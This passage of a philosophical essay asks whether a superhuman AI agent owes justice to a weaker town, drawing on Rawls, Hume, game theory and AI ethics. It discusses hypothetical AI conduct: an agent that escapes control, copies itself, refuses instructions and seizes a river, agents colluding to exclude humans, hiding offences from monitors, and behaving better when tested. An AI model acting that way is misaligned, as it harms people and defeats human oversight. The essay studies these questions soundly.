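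Lister thinks reciprocity has a place in justice, because fair sharing is meant to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. But failing to contribute shows disrespect only if someone could contribute and refuses. If he is right, the agent could not excuse itself because the townspeople produce nothing it needs. He also thinks that some duties do not depend on reciprocity, such as the duties not to kill or torture, and to save someone from starving when this takes little sacrifice. So the agent would have to leave the town enough water to live on in any case, but its duty to share the surplus fairly would depend on some assurance that the townspeople would do their part.

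### Estlund on need and application

In *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, David Estlund (2016) separates the conditions in which people need rules for settling conflicts, the conditions in which such rules emerge, and the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. He thinks Hume's account may be right about need and emergence without settling where justice applies. Rough equality could therefore stay on the list of circumstances of justice without being required for justice to apply.

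He shows the gap by distinguishing rules, conventions and motives. Rules, in his sense, come with sanctions. People keep conventions without sanctions, but only as long as most others do too. Suppose that people who have long lived under fair conventions come to care about fairness for its own sake, and would act fairly whatever the others did. With this motive, they no longer need rules or conventions. But their interests still conflict, and they settle those conflicts by the same standard as before, so it would be odd to say that justice no longer applied to them.

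Estlund also asks who needs justice, and notes that some people might do better without any rules because they would "win the battles and weather the storms". Their advantage could explain why no rule ever emerges, but it does not show that a rule against them would be unjust. The same applies to a superhuman agent with nothing to gain from a water treaty. For justice to apply, Estlund requires only that conflicting interests or beliefs put the parties at odds, as when an agent and a town want the same water.

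Estlund is arguing against the idea that justice has no application among ideal people, rather than the idea that it has none among unequal people. He says that he believes, but does not argue, that an arrangement's failure to benefit everyone has no bearing on whether justice requires it. He therefore removes one argument for mutual-advantage theory, that justice does not apply to the strong because they do not need it. He does not refute a mutual-advantage theorist who simply defines justice as terms that benefit everyone.

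Estlund concedes much to those who think justice depends on human arrangements. There may be many fair ways to divide a river, such as by turns, by need or by length of use, and until the parties adopt one, nobody can say exactly how much water each may take. Still, he thinks some acts may be wrong under every fair arrangement. Taking the whole river from people who drink from it is a good candidate. An impartialist could therefore condemn that act before any institution existed, but could not say whether the agent wronged the town by taking 60 per cent of the flow rather than 50.

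Estlund also observes that a standard cannot condemn the absence of the conditions it needs in order to apply. If rough equality were such a condition for justice, a world under the complete control of one agent would be neither just nor unjust. If conflict between the parties is enough for justice to apply, people can call that world unjust, and they have a reason of justice not to bring it about.

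### Whether greater capability earns greater claims

An agent could accept all this and still hold that its interests count for more than a villager's, as most people think a villager's count for more than a sheep's. Rawls rules this out with a threshold. *A Theory of Justice* compares moral personality to the property of lying inside a circle, which all the points inside share equally even though some are nearer the centre. *A Life of One's Own* (2017) quotes Rawls's assumption that citizens have unequal capacities but all have them "at least to the essential minimum degree".

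Buchanan defends the same idea, which he calls the moral equality assumption. He thinks a being qualifies as a person if it can respond to reasons and take part in holding others to account. Someone who reasons twice as well as others is still only a person. If he is right, a superhuman agent could at most be one more person, with the same standing as each villager.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubts that this is the last threshold. He imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Most people think it permissible to kill one innocent person if this is the only way to save enough others. If the required number is a thousand, McMahan finds it plausible that one could permissibly kill an ordinary person to save only 900 or 950 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require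 saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He claims only that the idea is coherent and has some plausibility. His figures also assume that supra-persons live longer and can have much better lives than ours, and that part of the argument would not apply to an artificial agent that had no welfare.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) borrows a distinction between strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement matters, and weak ones, beyond which only large improvements do. A language school uses weak thresholds, since small differences in Spanish don't affect which class a student joins, but a large enough difference moves the student up. Human equality is compatible with either kind, because people differ only moderately. Agar argues that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists, because there are already three statuses,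 those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, and because there is no limit to how far practical reasoning could improve.

Three cases are a small sample, as Agar admits, and they do not form a simple scale. Animals differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from other animals because they can answer for what they do. Buchanan can reasonably ask what new ability would mark the next step. Agar replies that we should not expect to understand it, just as someone who cannot follow Gödel's proof does not really understand his theorem. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as we accept a mathematician's word that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But the agent would gain a river if we agreed with it, while the mathematician gains nothing. Before deferring to the agent, people would also have to know that it was sincere.

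If Agar is right, even a perfectly just agent might be dangerous. He assumes his higher beings never abuse their power and treat people exactly as they deserve. They might still sacrifice people for large benefits to themselves, as medical researchers sacrifice monkeys, and he expects few of those benefits to reach the victims. The victims could not legitimately complain about the sacrifice, only about the earlier decision to create such beings. He concludes that it is wrong to risk creating them.

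In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Thomas Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails, but that the arrival of beings with higher moral status need not worsen the overall distribution of protection from harm. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he is sympathetic to Agar's claim that such beings are possible but disputes the claim that creating them would be wrong. All these writers have enhanced humans or similar creatures in mind, so their conclusions apply to machines only if machines can have moral status.

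Even a strong threshold would not guarantee equal shares. A doctor with a single dose gives it to the patient who needs it most, without thinking that this patient counts for more. Similarly, an agent with many more interests than a villager, or much stronger ones, might be entitled to more of the water without having higher status. To protect the town from this argument, impartialists need a limit on what anyone may take from others, however much the taker would gain. Scanlon's one-by-one comparison supplies part of that limit, since it stops the agent from adding up a million small gains to outweigh one family's thirst.

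### A duty that nothing makes effective

If the impartialists are right, an agent that diverts the river does the town an injustice, but the town still has no water. Kant would not regard this as an objection, since he says that pure sincerity in friendship would be required of everyone even if there had never been a sincere friend. The townspeople could fairly answer that they already knew the agent was wrong, and that knowing this does not restore their water.

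The duty would still make some difference. If the agent violates it, the townspeople can complain of injustice, not just misfortune, and outsiders who help them resist are defending a right. Justice also gives people who have not yet built such an agent a reason to make it respect the town's claim or not to build it. Mutual-advantage theorists can also advise against building an agent that will ruin everyone, but only for prudential reasons.

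Rawls took the problem of compliance more seriously than Kant did. Lister quotes his remark that even among people with a sense of justice, compliance with a cooperative venture depends on "the belief that others will do their part". Rawls therefore looked for principles that enough people would be willing to keep. An agent with no sense of justice and nothing to fear from breaking the rules would undermine people's belief that others will comply. On Lister's account, people would then have no duty to share fairly with the agent, though they would still have a duty not to be cruel to it if it could suffer.

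Two of Estlund's three mechanisms, rules and conventions, may not restrain a superhuman agent. Rules need a sanction that the agent would mind, and there may be no one who can impose it. Conventions work only for a party that cares whether others keep complying. If neither restrains the agent, the town's protection depends entirely on the third mechanism, the agent's own motives.

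## The view that shared conventions can protect the weak

A convention might still restrain an agent that the town cannot punish, if the agent needed others who would punish it on the town's behalf. A large company may pay a small supplier who cannot afford a lawyer, because its other suppliers would hear of a default and stop giving it credit. Some philosophers who regard justice as a set of conventions think it can protect weak people in the same way. Theirs is a mutual-advantage theory, but it counts what each party gains from everyone it deals with, including those it could not safely exploit.

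### Dependence in place of equal strength

Cruise's reading of Hume weakens the requirement of equal strength. He applies Hume's method of opposite extremes to the relation between the parties. One extreme is the solitary beings, who need nobody, and the other is complete dependence. Cruise thinks the feeble creatures fall outside justice because they need people and have nothing to give in return. Hume also leaves animals outside society, although many are at least as strong as people. Cruise infers that Hume means equality in the abilities to communicate, coordinate, and hold one another to account.

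If Cruise is right, justice protects weak people only when the strong need something from them. An agent that could crush the town but relied on its engineers would owe the town justice. If it needed nothing from the town, it would owe only kindness, though Cruise thinks duties of kindness can be strict.

In *The circumstances of justice* (2006), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that the usual conditions for justice are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are not sufficient because they all hold in Hobbes's state of nature and in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no justice. He replaces them with two conditions based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is strict if any party that made such a change would do worse.

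- The parties face a problem with several strict equilibria, and in each of these at least one party gets less than its best possible payoff.
- They all know that everyone is rational and is doing their part in a strict equilibrium where no party gets its best possible payoff.

In his later work, Vanderschraaf gives the example of two musicians who each need quiet to practise. Each would like the whole day, but they can divide it in several ways. Once one musician plays in the mornings and the other in the evenings, each would lose by playing out of turn. Each has given up some time so that the other can have more, and he thinks justice requires this kind of sacrifice.

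Neither condition is about strength. But nothing a helpless town does affects the agent, so the two alone would not face a problem like the musicians'. The town's protection would have to come from a larger group.

### How other strong parties could restrain an agent

Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even when it would not be in a single meeting. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each party gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two parties will both cheat if they meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then never cooperate again.

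Whether this policy works depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for a party that is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

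3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So two parties who value the next round at least half as much as this one can keep an agreement without any court.

If one party is a superhuman agent and the other is a town that cannot punish it, the agent gets 5 in every round if it exploits the town by taking the river, and 3 if it holds back. Exploitation is worth more at any discount factor, so patience no longer gives the agent a reason to hold back, even if it plans a thousand years ahead.

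Suppose next that several other strong parties deal with the agent, and that their cooperation is worth c to it in each round. They follow a rule of never again cooperating with anyone who exploits the weak. If the agent diverts the river, it gains g in every round, but it loses c in every round after the first. It does at least as well by leaving the river alone if

g/(1 − δ) ≤ δc/(1 − δ), or g ≤ δc.

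With c = 10 and δ = 0.9, the rule protects the town against any temptation worth up to 9 per round. If the agent could gain from a theft only once, the limit would rise to 90, because the agent would be giving up lasting cooperation for a single gain.

This condition does not depend on the town's own strength. In a world with several superhuman agents, one might design chips, another run the power grid, and a third make medicines. Even if none of them needed the town, each would leave the town's river alone if the others refused to trade with it otherwise and their trade was worth enough to it.

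The other agents would have to know about the offence. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study a Prisoner's Dilemma in a large population, where each player's strategy depends only on her own record and her current opponent's. Strangers in such a population can punish an offence only if it appears on the offender's record. If the others in the example above have only a one-in-ten chance in each round of discovering that the agent is exploiting the town, the largest temptation they can deter falls from 9 to about 4.7. An agent skilled at hiding its conduct could therefore exploit others a good deal without being punished.

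The agents would also need a reason to punish offenders, because an agent that stops trading with an offender loses the benefits of that trade. Another rule could treat anyone who keeps trading with an offender as an offender too, but the agents would then have to monitor who trades with whom as well as how each agent treats people.

### Helping people who cannot help in return

The convention described so far only prevents harm. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) considers whether a convention could also lead people to help those who can never repay them. He starts with a practice from some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workmates held a collection for anyone too ill to work.

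In each period of his model, one randomly chosen worker is ill, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. All the workers start in "good standing". The rule is that the others contribute if and only if the sick worker is in good standing. A worker who refuses a required contribution loses good standing, and regains it by making a required contribution later. If the practice is likely enough to continue, each worker does best to follow the rule as long as the others do. Punishing an offender saves the others money, since they don't contribute when the offender is ill.

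Sugden then supposes that a few of the workers can never contribute, and that the others always treat them as being in good standing. This can be a convention too. Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution lowers the giver's welfare by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If all ten can contribute, each gains an average of 1.8 per period compared with having no scheme. If two cannot, the other eight still gain 1.2 each. But if six cannot, the remaining four gain nothing. Human beings might greatly outnumber superhuman agents, so a scheme in which the agents supported humans could last only if helping each person took very little from the agents.

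Vanderschraaf built a similar model, the Provider–Recipient game, and developed it in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). In the game, as Eriksson explains it in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), members of a community meet in pairs. The provider produces a good and decides how much to offer the other member, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. Members move between these roles at random.

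A provider who kept everything when paired with an inactive recipient would risk nothing in that round. To deter this, the convention divides members into innocent and guilty, and anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and active recipients reject every offer from a guilty provider. So people who can retaliate punish a provider for shortchanging someone who cannot.

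Members are inactive often enough that they all do better when providers share with everyone than when providers keep everything or share only with active recipients. Vanderschraaf adds that even a provider who only ever meets inactive recipients gains from equal sharing if she is inactive herself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

These results support Vanderschraaf's earlier claim, in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), that a mutual-advantage theory does not have to reserve all the benefits for those who contribute, as critics often assume it must. He thinks the real worry is that the theory might include too much, since a society without this requirement might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. By the same reasoning, a society of superhuman agents might include human beings.

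Sugden is not persuaded that such arrangements are mutually advantageous. He points out that two people would have no reason to make an agreement if only one of them could ever give help. He thinks people might still extend an existing scheme to the helpless, out of humanity or because people tend to apply a rule beyond the cases it arose from. Once everyone expects this, anyone refused help feels resentment, and bystanders sympathise. For a follower of Hume, moral obligation consists of such feelings, and Sugden does not see why it matters whether anyone calls it an obligation of justice. But his explanation depends on human psychology. Superhuman agents might maintain a mutual insurance scheme for centuries without ever feeling that it was cruel to leave people out.

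The label also affects what the town may claim. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that people may receive the benefits of justice without having any claim of their own to them. Suppose the agent leaves the river alone because of its understanding with other agents. If its duty is to them alone, they can release it from that duty, perhaps in return for electricity from a new dam. The town would lose its water, but only the other agents would have had standing to complain, and they agreed to the dam.

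### A convention that leaves people out

Eriksson's main objection is that strong parties can do even better by excluding those who will never contribute. In the example of the ten workers, the eight who can contribute gain 1.2 each if they support the other two, but 1.4 if they support only one another. Superhuman agents would face the same choice. Suppose trade with the other agents is worth 10 per round to each agent, and exploiting people is worth 6. Each agent then gets 10 under a convention that protects people, but 16 under one that punishes only offences against other agents. Either convention could last once it was in place, since no agent would gain by breaking it alone.

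The models therefore show that a convention can protect the weak, but they do not give self-interested parties a reason to choose one that does. Eriksson remarks that a suitable system of punishment can uphold almost any behaviour among such parties. Game theorists call the family of results to this effect the folk theorem.

A defender of the convention might reply that the strong may later become weak. Healthy people support insurance for the sick because they may fall ill themselves. Similarly, a superhuman agent might expect newer agents to surpass it, which would give it some interest in a rule that protected weaker agents. But Eriksson points out that healthy people could insure one another and still exclude anyone who was plainly and permanently disabled. In the same way, superhuman agents could protect outdated agents and exclude human beings, since they could easily tell the two apart.

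Vanderschraaf could stipulate that the convention must include everyone, but Eriksson argues that this would add a moral assumption that does not follow from mutual advantage. Vanderschraaf makes the same complaint about Gauthier, whose agents respect one another's property before they bargain. Vanderschraaf does limit acceptable conventions to those that would not need renegotiation if the gains from cooperation grew or shrank, but a convention that excluded people could apparently pass this test too. According to the summary of *Strategic Justice*, the theory explains why justice *requires* protection for the most vulnerable. Sugden reads the theory as permitting such protection without requiring it, and the game supports only this weaker claim.

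Van Schoelandt separates three charges against mutual-advantage theories: that they cannot protect the vulnerable, that they do not guarantee protection, and that they probably will not provide it. He thinks Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. He concedes the second but replies that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The third is the most serious for people living among superhuman agents, and whether it holds depends on the circumstances. If the agents arrived one at a time in an economy where nobody traded with those who abused people, each newcomer would do best to comply. To get the extra 6 per round, they would all have to stop complying together. People often find such changes hard to organise, but agents that could communicate quickly and privately might not.

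Hume's remarks about American Indians and women offer some historical evidence on this view. The European powers were strong and had reason to restrain themselves towards one another, and they used this restraint to share out the gains. In 1494 the Spanish and Portuguese crowns signed a treaty dividing newly found lands outside Europe between them, without consulting the inhabitants. The existence of several strong powers did not protect the weak in this case, because the powers' agreement covered only themselves.

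Sugden finds it hard to know how Hume would support his charge that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. Cruise's reading suggests that the Indians could talk, trade, make agreements and resist, so they and the Europeans could owe one another justice, whatever the Europeans chose to imagine. But this answer loses its force wherever settlers no longer needed anything from the Indians.

Men's alliance against women was a convention of exclusion that partly failed. Hume thought women's charm commonly broke it up. Even if that explanation is wrong, such alliances depend on their members standing together, and some members may value their ties to particular outsiders more than the benefits of exclusion. Artificial agents that worked closely with different groups of people might abandon an alliance against humans for the same reason.

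This protection reaches only those who have an ally among the strong. Eriksson adds that a person whose life depends on making someone feel loved is open to abuse. Men depended on women for children and much of their daily comfort, yet married women in Britain did not gain full control of their property until more than a century after Hume wrote.

### One dominant agent

This mechanism depends on the agent's need for other strong parties. If a single agent could dominate all the others, or do without them, their cooperation would be worth nothing to it (c = 0). The limit δc would then also be 0, and the agent would gain by exploiting people whenever it wanted anything they had. Vanderschraaf's punishments would also fail, because the agent would never need anyone to accept its offers.

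The protection would weaken before the agent became dominant. Suppose that in each round the agent has a 30 per cent chance of becoming independent of the others. A threat to stop trading with it matters only until then, so the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the largest temptation the others can deter falls from 9 to 6.3. If the agent knew exactly when it would become independent, the threat would not deter it from an offence just beforehand.

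The other agents would therefore have their own reasons to stop any one agent from becoming dominant, since it could exploit them too. Their rivalry might benefit the town even if none of them cared about it. But the presence of many agents does not show that they are rivals. If a thousand copies of one system shared the same goals and never punished one another, the town would be no safer than beside a single agent.

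## The view that an artificial agent is no party to justice, and its makers are

The views examined so far disagree about when a superhuman agent would owe people justice, but they all allow that it could. Some philosophers deny this because they think an artificial agent, however capable, is not a moral agent, a being that can have duties and act on them. On their view, if it diverted the river and the town lost its water, the agent would be no more guilty of injustice than a flood is. Any injustice would be the fault of the people who built the agent, put it to work or failed to regulate it.

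The best argument for this view starts from a point that impartialists accept, that only a being able to recognise reasons and act on them can have duties. Nobody reproaches a chess program for being ruthless, and a program that plays better chess is no closer to deserving reproach. Greater capability therefore makes no difference to whether a machine has duties. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), which takes the other side, cites a religious version of the argument. In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV writes that artificial intelligences lack consciousness and a moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or "bear responsibility for consequences". His remark groups feeling, moral judgement and responsibility together, but a machine might have one of these without the others.

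### Feeling, reasons and blame

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms without it "moral zombies", because they might behave like moral agents without being moral agents. She argues that only a being that can feel pain understands what it means to inflict pain. An agent might predict exactly how many townspeople would die of thirst and still not understand why this is bad.

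The argument that an agent must be sentient is stronger for kindness than for justice. A debtor can see that he owes money without imagining how the lender feels, and a dishonest lawyer can wrong a man by taking his inheritance even if the man never suffers from it. Someone who thinks justice requires sentience has to explain what feeling adds to an understanding of debts and promises.

Another proposed requirement is the ability to act for moral reasons, not merely in line with them. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges children the fair price because a good reputation helps his business, not because duty requires it. An agent that left the river alone only because its training had penalised diversions would be similar. Still, the shopkeeper has a duty of honesty even if he never acts from it, because he could. So the question is whether an artificial agent could ever act for a moral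 reason. Christine Korsgaard calls the relevant ability normative self-government, the capacity to ask whether something that inclines us to act is a good reason, and to act on the answer.

Some philosophers also require that a moral agent be something we can appropriately blame. Blaming someone involves more than tracing harm to them, since engineers can trace a flood to a cracked dam without blaming the dam. Blame usually demands that the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong and feel remorse, so an apology from an agent without feelings would not fully meet the demand. Robert Sparrow argues that machines cannot be moral partly because they cannot feel remorse.

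However, a being may have duties without being fully blameworthy. Parents tell a four-year-old that he ought not to take his sister's toys, and they mean it, though they hold him only partly responsible if he does. Blaming an agent could also be right even if no one could punish it, just as a debtor who flees abroad still owes the money.

### What the makers would owe

Even if the agent has no duties, justice still governs how people treat one another. This is an advantage for anyone who accepts Hume's or Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice, because those circumstances can hold between the town and the makers even if they do not hold between the town and the agent. The agent might be able to dominate the town, but its makers usually cannot, because a court can fine a company and seize its property.

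Developers would owe the town careful testing before release. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025, working paper updated 2026) argue that AI agents should meet standards, as other dangerous products do, for the sake of everyone they affect and not only their users. Testers should attack the agents to find weaknesses, and should test several together because groups can produce effects that no agent produces alone. Developers would also have to make each act traceable to the system that did it. Chai and Railton expect this to be difficult, since the agent that drives a car runs partly on distant computers, and companies continually update and replace their systems.

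Owners decide where an agent works and what it can control. An owner who put an agent in charge of a reservoir would owe it to the people downstream to supervise the agent and have a working way to shut it off. He might also owe them compensation for an accident that was not his fault, as the keeper of a dangerous animal often does. Chai and Railton add that societies require drivers to pass a test but have hardly considered what people should learn before they use a capable AI agent.

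States would have to set and enforce these standards, forbid any use that nobody could be held responsible for, and compensate the town if the company went bankrupt. Whether the law should treat the agent itself as a legal person is a separate question. States would also have duties to one another, since an agent released in one country could take a river in another. Chai and Railton think international control would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons, because so many groups can develop AI agents and they are hard to monitor.

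### Acting from principle without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar challenge the claim that a machine without feelings cannot be a party to justice. They start from Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which anyone with the two "moral powers" that make up moral personality is a full and equal member of society. These powers are the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience. They do not think any present system has both powers. One of them had earlier defended giving up Rawls's account rather than accepting artificial persons.

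For Rawls, someone with a sense of justice can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them rather than merely in accordance with them. The first two abilities are intellectual skills, which people could test in a machine much as teachers test them in students. Acting *from* fair terms is harder to attribute to a machine, because it seems to need an inner motive.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore ask what purpose this requirement serves in Rawls's theory. Rawls wanted to distinguish a just society from a truce, in which each side keeps the rules only while this suits it. For example, two religious factions may tolerate each other because neither can win a war, and one may begin persecuting the other as soon as it becomes stronger. Their compliance depends on the balance of power, whatever they feel while they comply. So on this interpretation, people act from a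 principle when they are disposed to follow it in all the political circumstances they might face, including those in which they would gain by breaking it. A machine could have this disposition without feeling anything. Developers might produce it through training, a written constitution that guides the system, or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions.

A superhuman agent could profit by breaking the rules. One of Gauthier's constrained maximisers would have no reason to keep them once it no longer needed the town. But an agent with a sense of justice, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe it, would still leave the river alone after building its own power station. If they are right, such an agent could have obligations of justice and comply with them without rough equality.

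Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that nobody can prove what moves an agent, but they point out that Kant thought people could not be certain of their own motives either. In some ways machines are easier to test than people. Researchers could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applied the same principles. They could also alter its internal representations to find out which ones cause its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise a test and behave better than usual, but they set this problem aside. The problem would be serious for a superhuman agent, since no safe test could give it real power over a town.

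A sceptic might object that reliable obedience is not a sense of justice. If a man tried to rob a bank every morning and a guard always stopped him, we would not call him just. An agent whose monitor blocked its unjust plans seems much like this man. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that the monitor is part of the agent, as a conscience is part of a person. This reply is more convincing if the agent's understanding of justice also shapes the plans it makes, so training seems a better route to a sense of justice than an external block.

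An agent that takes the river may still have a duty to leave it alone, because Rawls requires only a capacity for a sense of justice. Human thieves have this capacity but fail to use it, and an agent might too. If Rawls required the sense itself, and its mark is complying even when one could gain by cheating, an agent that took the river would seem to lack it. The agent would then have no duty to leave the river alone, and the worst agents could do no wrong. Evidence of an unused capacity could be that the agent had honoured similar claims before, or that it could state the town's objection fairly and had changed its plans in response to such objections elsewhere. Without such evidence, it would be hard to distinguish an unjust agent from a very clever machine with no sense of justice at all.

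Rawls requires the other moral power, the capacity for a conception of the good, because someone with no aims would have no reason to join a cooperative scheme. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an artist who cares about her work but not about her own happiness. A machine could similarly aim at discovery or at helping others. The capacity for a conception of the good matters mostly for what the machine could claim from people.

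They also ask defenders of a sentience requirement what sentience would add to a party's ability to cooperate. They imagine people refusing machines any share of a society's wealth because the machines lack "real" understanding, even though the machines kept fair terms and helped produce that wealth. In another example, a machine that already has both moral powers receives an upgrade that gives it the dim sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. It would be strange if this upgrade turned the machine from a thing into a person, or turned its taking of a river from an accident into an injustice.

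Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument makes it plausible that an artificial agent could have duties of justice, but leaves two large gaps. They think present language models can analyse moral questions well but do not act on their conclusions consistently. They also doubt that Rawls's circumstances of justice would hold for artificial persons, which could copy themselves, last indefinitely, and run on electricity rather than food. Aristotle observed that gods do not need to live in a city, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether artificial persons would need to. An agent might therefore be able to cooperate fairly but have no selfish reason to.

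### Holding an agent to account without a conscience

Chai and Railton start from agency in general. They identify seven capacities that make something an agent: representing its surroundings and options, having goals, forming expectations about results, making decisions, planning and monitoring its own conduct, learning from error, and doing all this with some independence. These capacities come in degrees. A sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef has a few of them, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner.

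None of the seven is a moral capacity, but Chai and Railton think that an agent which can also follow norms could be answerable to the law, as corporations already are. A corporation can outlive all its members and pursue goals that none of them has individually. Courts can fine it or break it up, although it has no unified mind and feels no remorse. A court could likewise restrict an AI agent's resources or freedom of action. This would set back the agent's goals, and the agent could learn from it.

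The comparison with corporations shows that sanctions can work on something that feels nothing. But a corporation acts through people, who may feel ashamed, refuse an order or go to prison. Sanctions also need someone strong enough to impose them. Chai and Railton hope that other AI agents will help restrain a dominant one, but this has the same weaknesses as relying on conventions among strong parties.

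### Virtue and domestication

On an intermediate position, a machine need not be a full moral agent, but its good conduct must come from something like good character. Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, argue that people can be assured that a human-level or superintelligent system is safe only if it embodies something like virtue. Engineers often try to give a system the right goals, preferences, or utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically. Wallach and Vallor object that none of these has ethical significance in itself. A utility function can rank a poisoned river above a clean one as easily as the reverse. A virtue in the Aristotelian tradition, by contrast, is a settled disposition to notice what matters in a situation and respond well to it.

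*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) is more optimistic. It proposes that machines learn virtue by imitating good people, and claims that a machine with temperance and friendship toward humans would pose no control problem. This is nearly true by definition, since an agent that wanted little and cared about the townspeople would not take their river. The hard part is producing these virtues and knowing that one has succeeded.

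Aristotle thought full virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, treat this ability as a power that does not reduce to regular sequences of events. If they are right, a system that only learned regularities from examples of good conduct would lack it. Such a system might behave well in familiar cases but badly in new ones. This would be especially dangerous in a superhuman agent, which could create situations nobody had faced before.

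Another position is that machines will not become moral agents and should be domesticated instead. It starts from "deep agential diversity", meaning that a society's members differ in kind in their abilities, vulnerability and moral standing. People already live with agents that are not moral. Dogs guide blind people, herd sheep and learn not to bite, though they cannot ask whether that rule is fair. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, but people no longer think a pig can be guilty, and its owner has to answer for what it does.

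Supporters of domestication think that builders of moral machines face a dilemma. A machine meant to have human moral agency will fall short, because human beings question and revise the rules they live under, while a machine that only follows rules reliably is not a moral agent. These supporters think the usual comparison with raising children fails for the same reason, since children grow up to help write the rules. They conclude that people should decide what each kind of machine may do. People should be more cautious when a machine acts more independently or its users are more vulnerable, and should ban a machine if its owners cannot make it safe.

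This is sensible advice for a delivery robot, and perhaps for most present systems. But domestication depends on people being the stronger party. They made animals safe over many generations by controlling which ones bred, and they could confine or kill an animal that remained dangerous. They would have no such control over a superhuman agent that had escaped supervision. The comparison also suits the narrow systems of a few years ago better than present ones, which can follow long constitutions and discuss whether a rule is fair. If an agent could dispute the terms of its training, as a dog cannot, and acted on its conclusions, it would have much of what machines must lack for the comparison to hold.

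### A system that nobody can direct

Suppose a company builds an agent to run its data centres. The agent passes every available test, the regulator approves it and its owner supervises it with care. Years later, it has copied itself onto machines in several countries and no longer accepts instructions. It diverts a town's river to cool its computers. Chai and Railton describe a smaller case, in which a self-driving car that met every safety standard causes an accident even though the person on board took due care. Neither the producer nor the user seems to be at fault.

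Someone who blames only the makers may answer that they were at fault for releasing a system that might escape control. This will often be true, and it denies companies an easy excuse. But the makers' fault lies in the risk they took at release. If two companies took the same risk and only one company's agent went on to take the river that supplied a town's water, the two companies would still have been equally careless. If the experts had good reason to think the agent was safe, the makers may not have been careless at all.

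Compensation can fill part of this gap. The company or the state could bring water to the town without admitting wrongdoing, and the townspeople might care more about getting water than about blame. But if the agent had also become stronger than the state, perhaps nobody could bring the water or restore the river. People cannot have a duty to do the impossible, and on this view the agent has no duties, so the town would have suffered only a misfortune.

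Blaming only the makers seems right if the agent is a runaway pump with no grasp of what a town is. It is much harder to accept if the agent has read the townspeople's petition, can explain why they may reasonably object, has given way to similar objections elsewhere, and takes the water anyway. In that case, blaming only the makers treats taking the water as a wrong that no one committed.

People can blame both the agent and its makers. A thief and the person who hired him can both be fully to blame for the same theft, and a court can punish a company and its director for the same fraud. The makers would therefore keep all their duties even if the agent had duties of its own. The makers' duties are most useful before release, when the town can still take them to court, but once the agent has escaped, it may be the only party able to give the river back.

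## Whether a superhuman agent would comply

An agent that had escaped its makers might owe the town its water and still keep it. Whether it would give the river back is a factual question that theories of justice do not answer. An agent that nobody could punish, and that needed nothing from the town, would comply only if its own aims led it to. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether great intelligence would give an agent such aims.

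### Intelligence and final goals

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, quote Stuart Armstrong's version, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Armstrong excludes goals too complex to be feasible and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be stupid.

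Bostrom's argument depends on defining intelligence, roughly, as skill at finding effective means to an end. An agent can use that skill for any end. Suppose an agent wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can, and the river would cool its machines. It could predict more accurately than any villager how many people would go thirsty if it took the water. But Hume argued that no one can derive what ought to be done from facts alone, and the agent would need some concern for the villagers before their predicted thirst gave it a reason to stop. Armstrong makes the same point about a chess computer, which would not start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

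Bostrom denies that the thesis depends on Hume's view that reason serves desires and does not choose them, as Cruz (2019) explains in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*. Even if Hume was wrong, and any fully rational being that recognised the good would want it, engineers might still build a system that was superb at finding means but lacked whatever else full rationality involves. That system could outplan every human opponent, and the fact that a fully rational mind would have behaved better would not make the town any safer.

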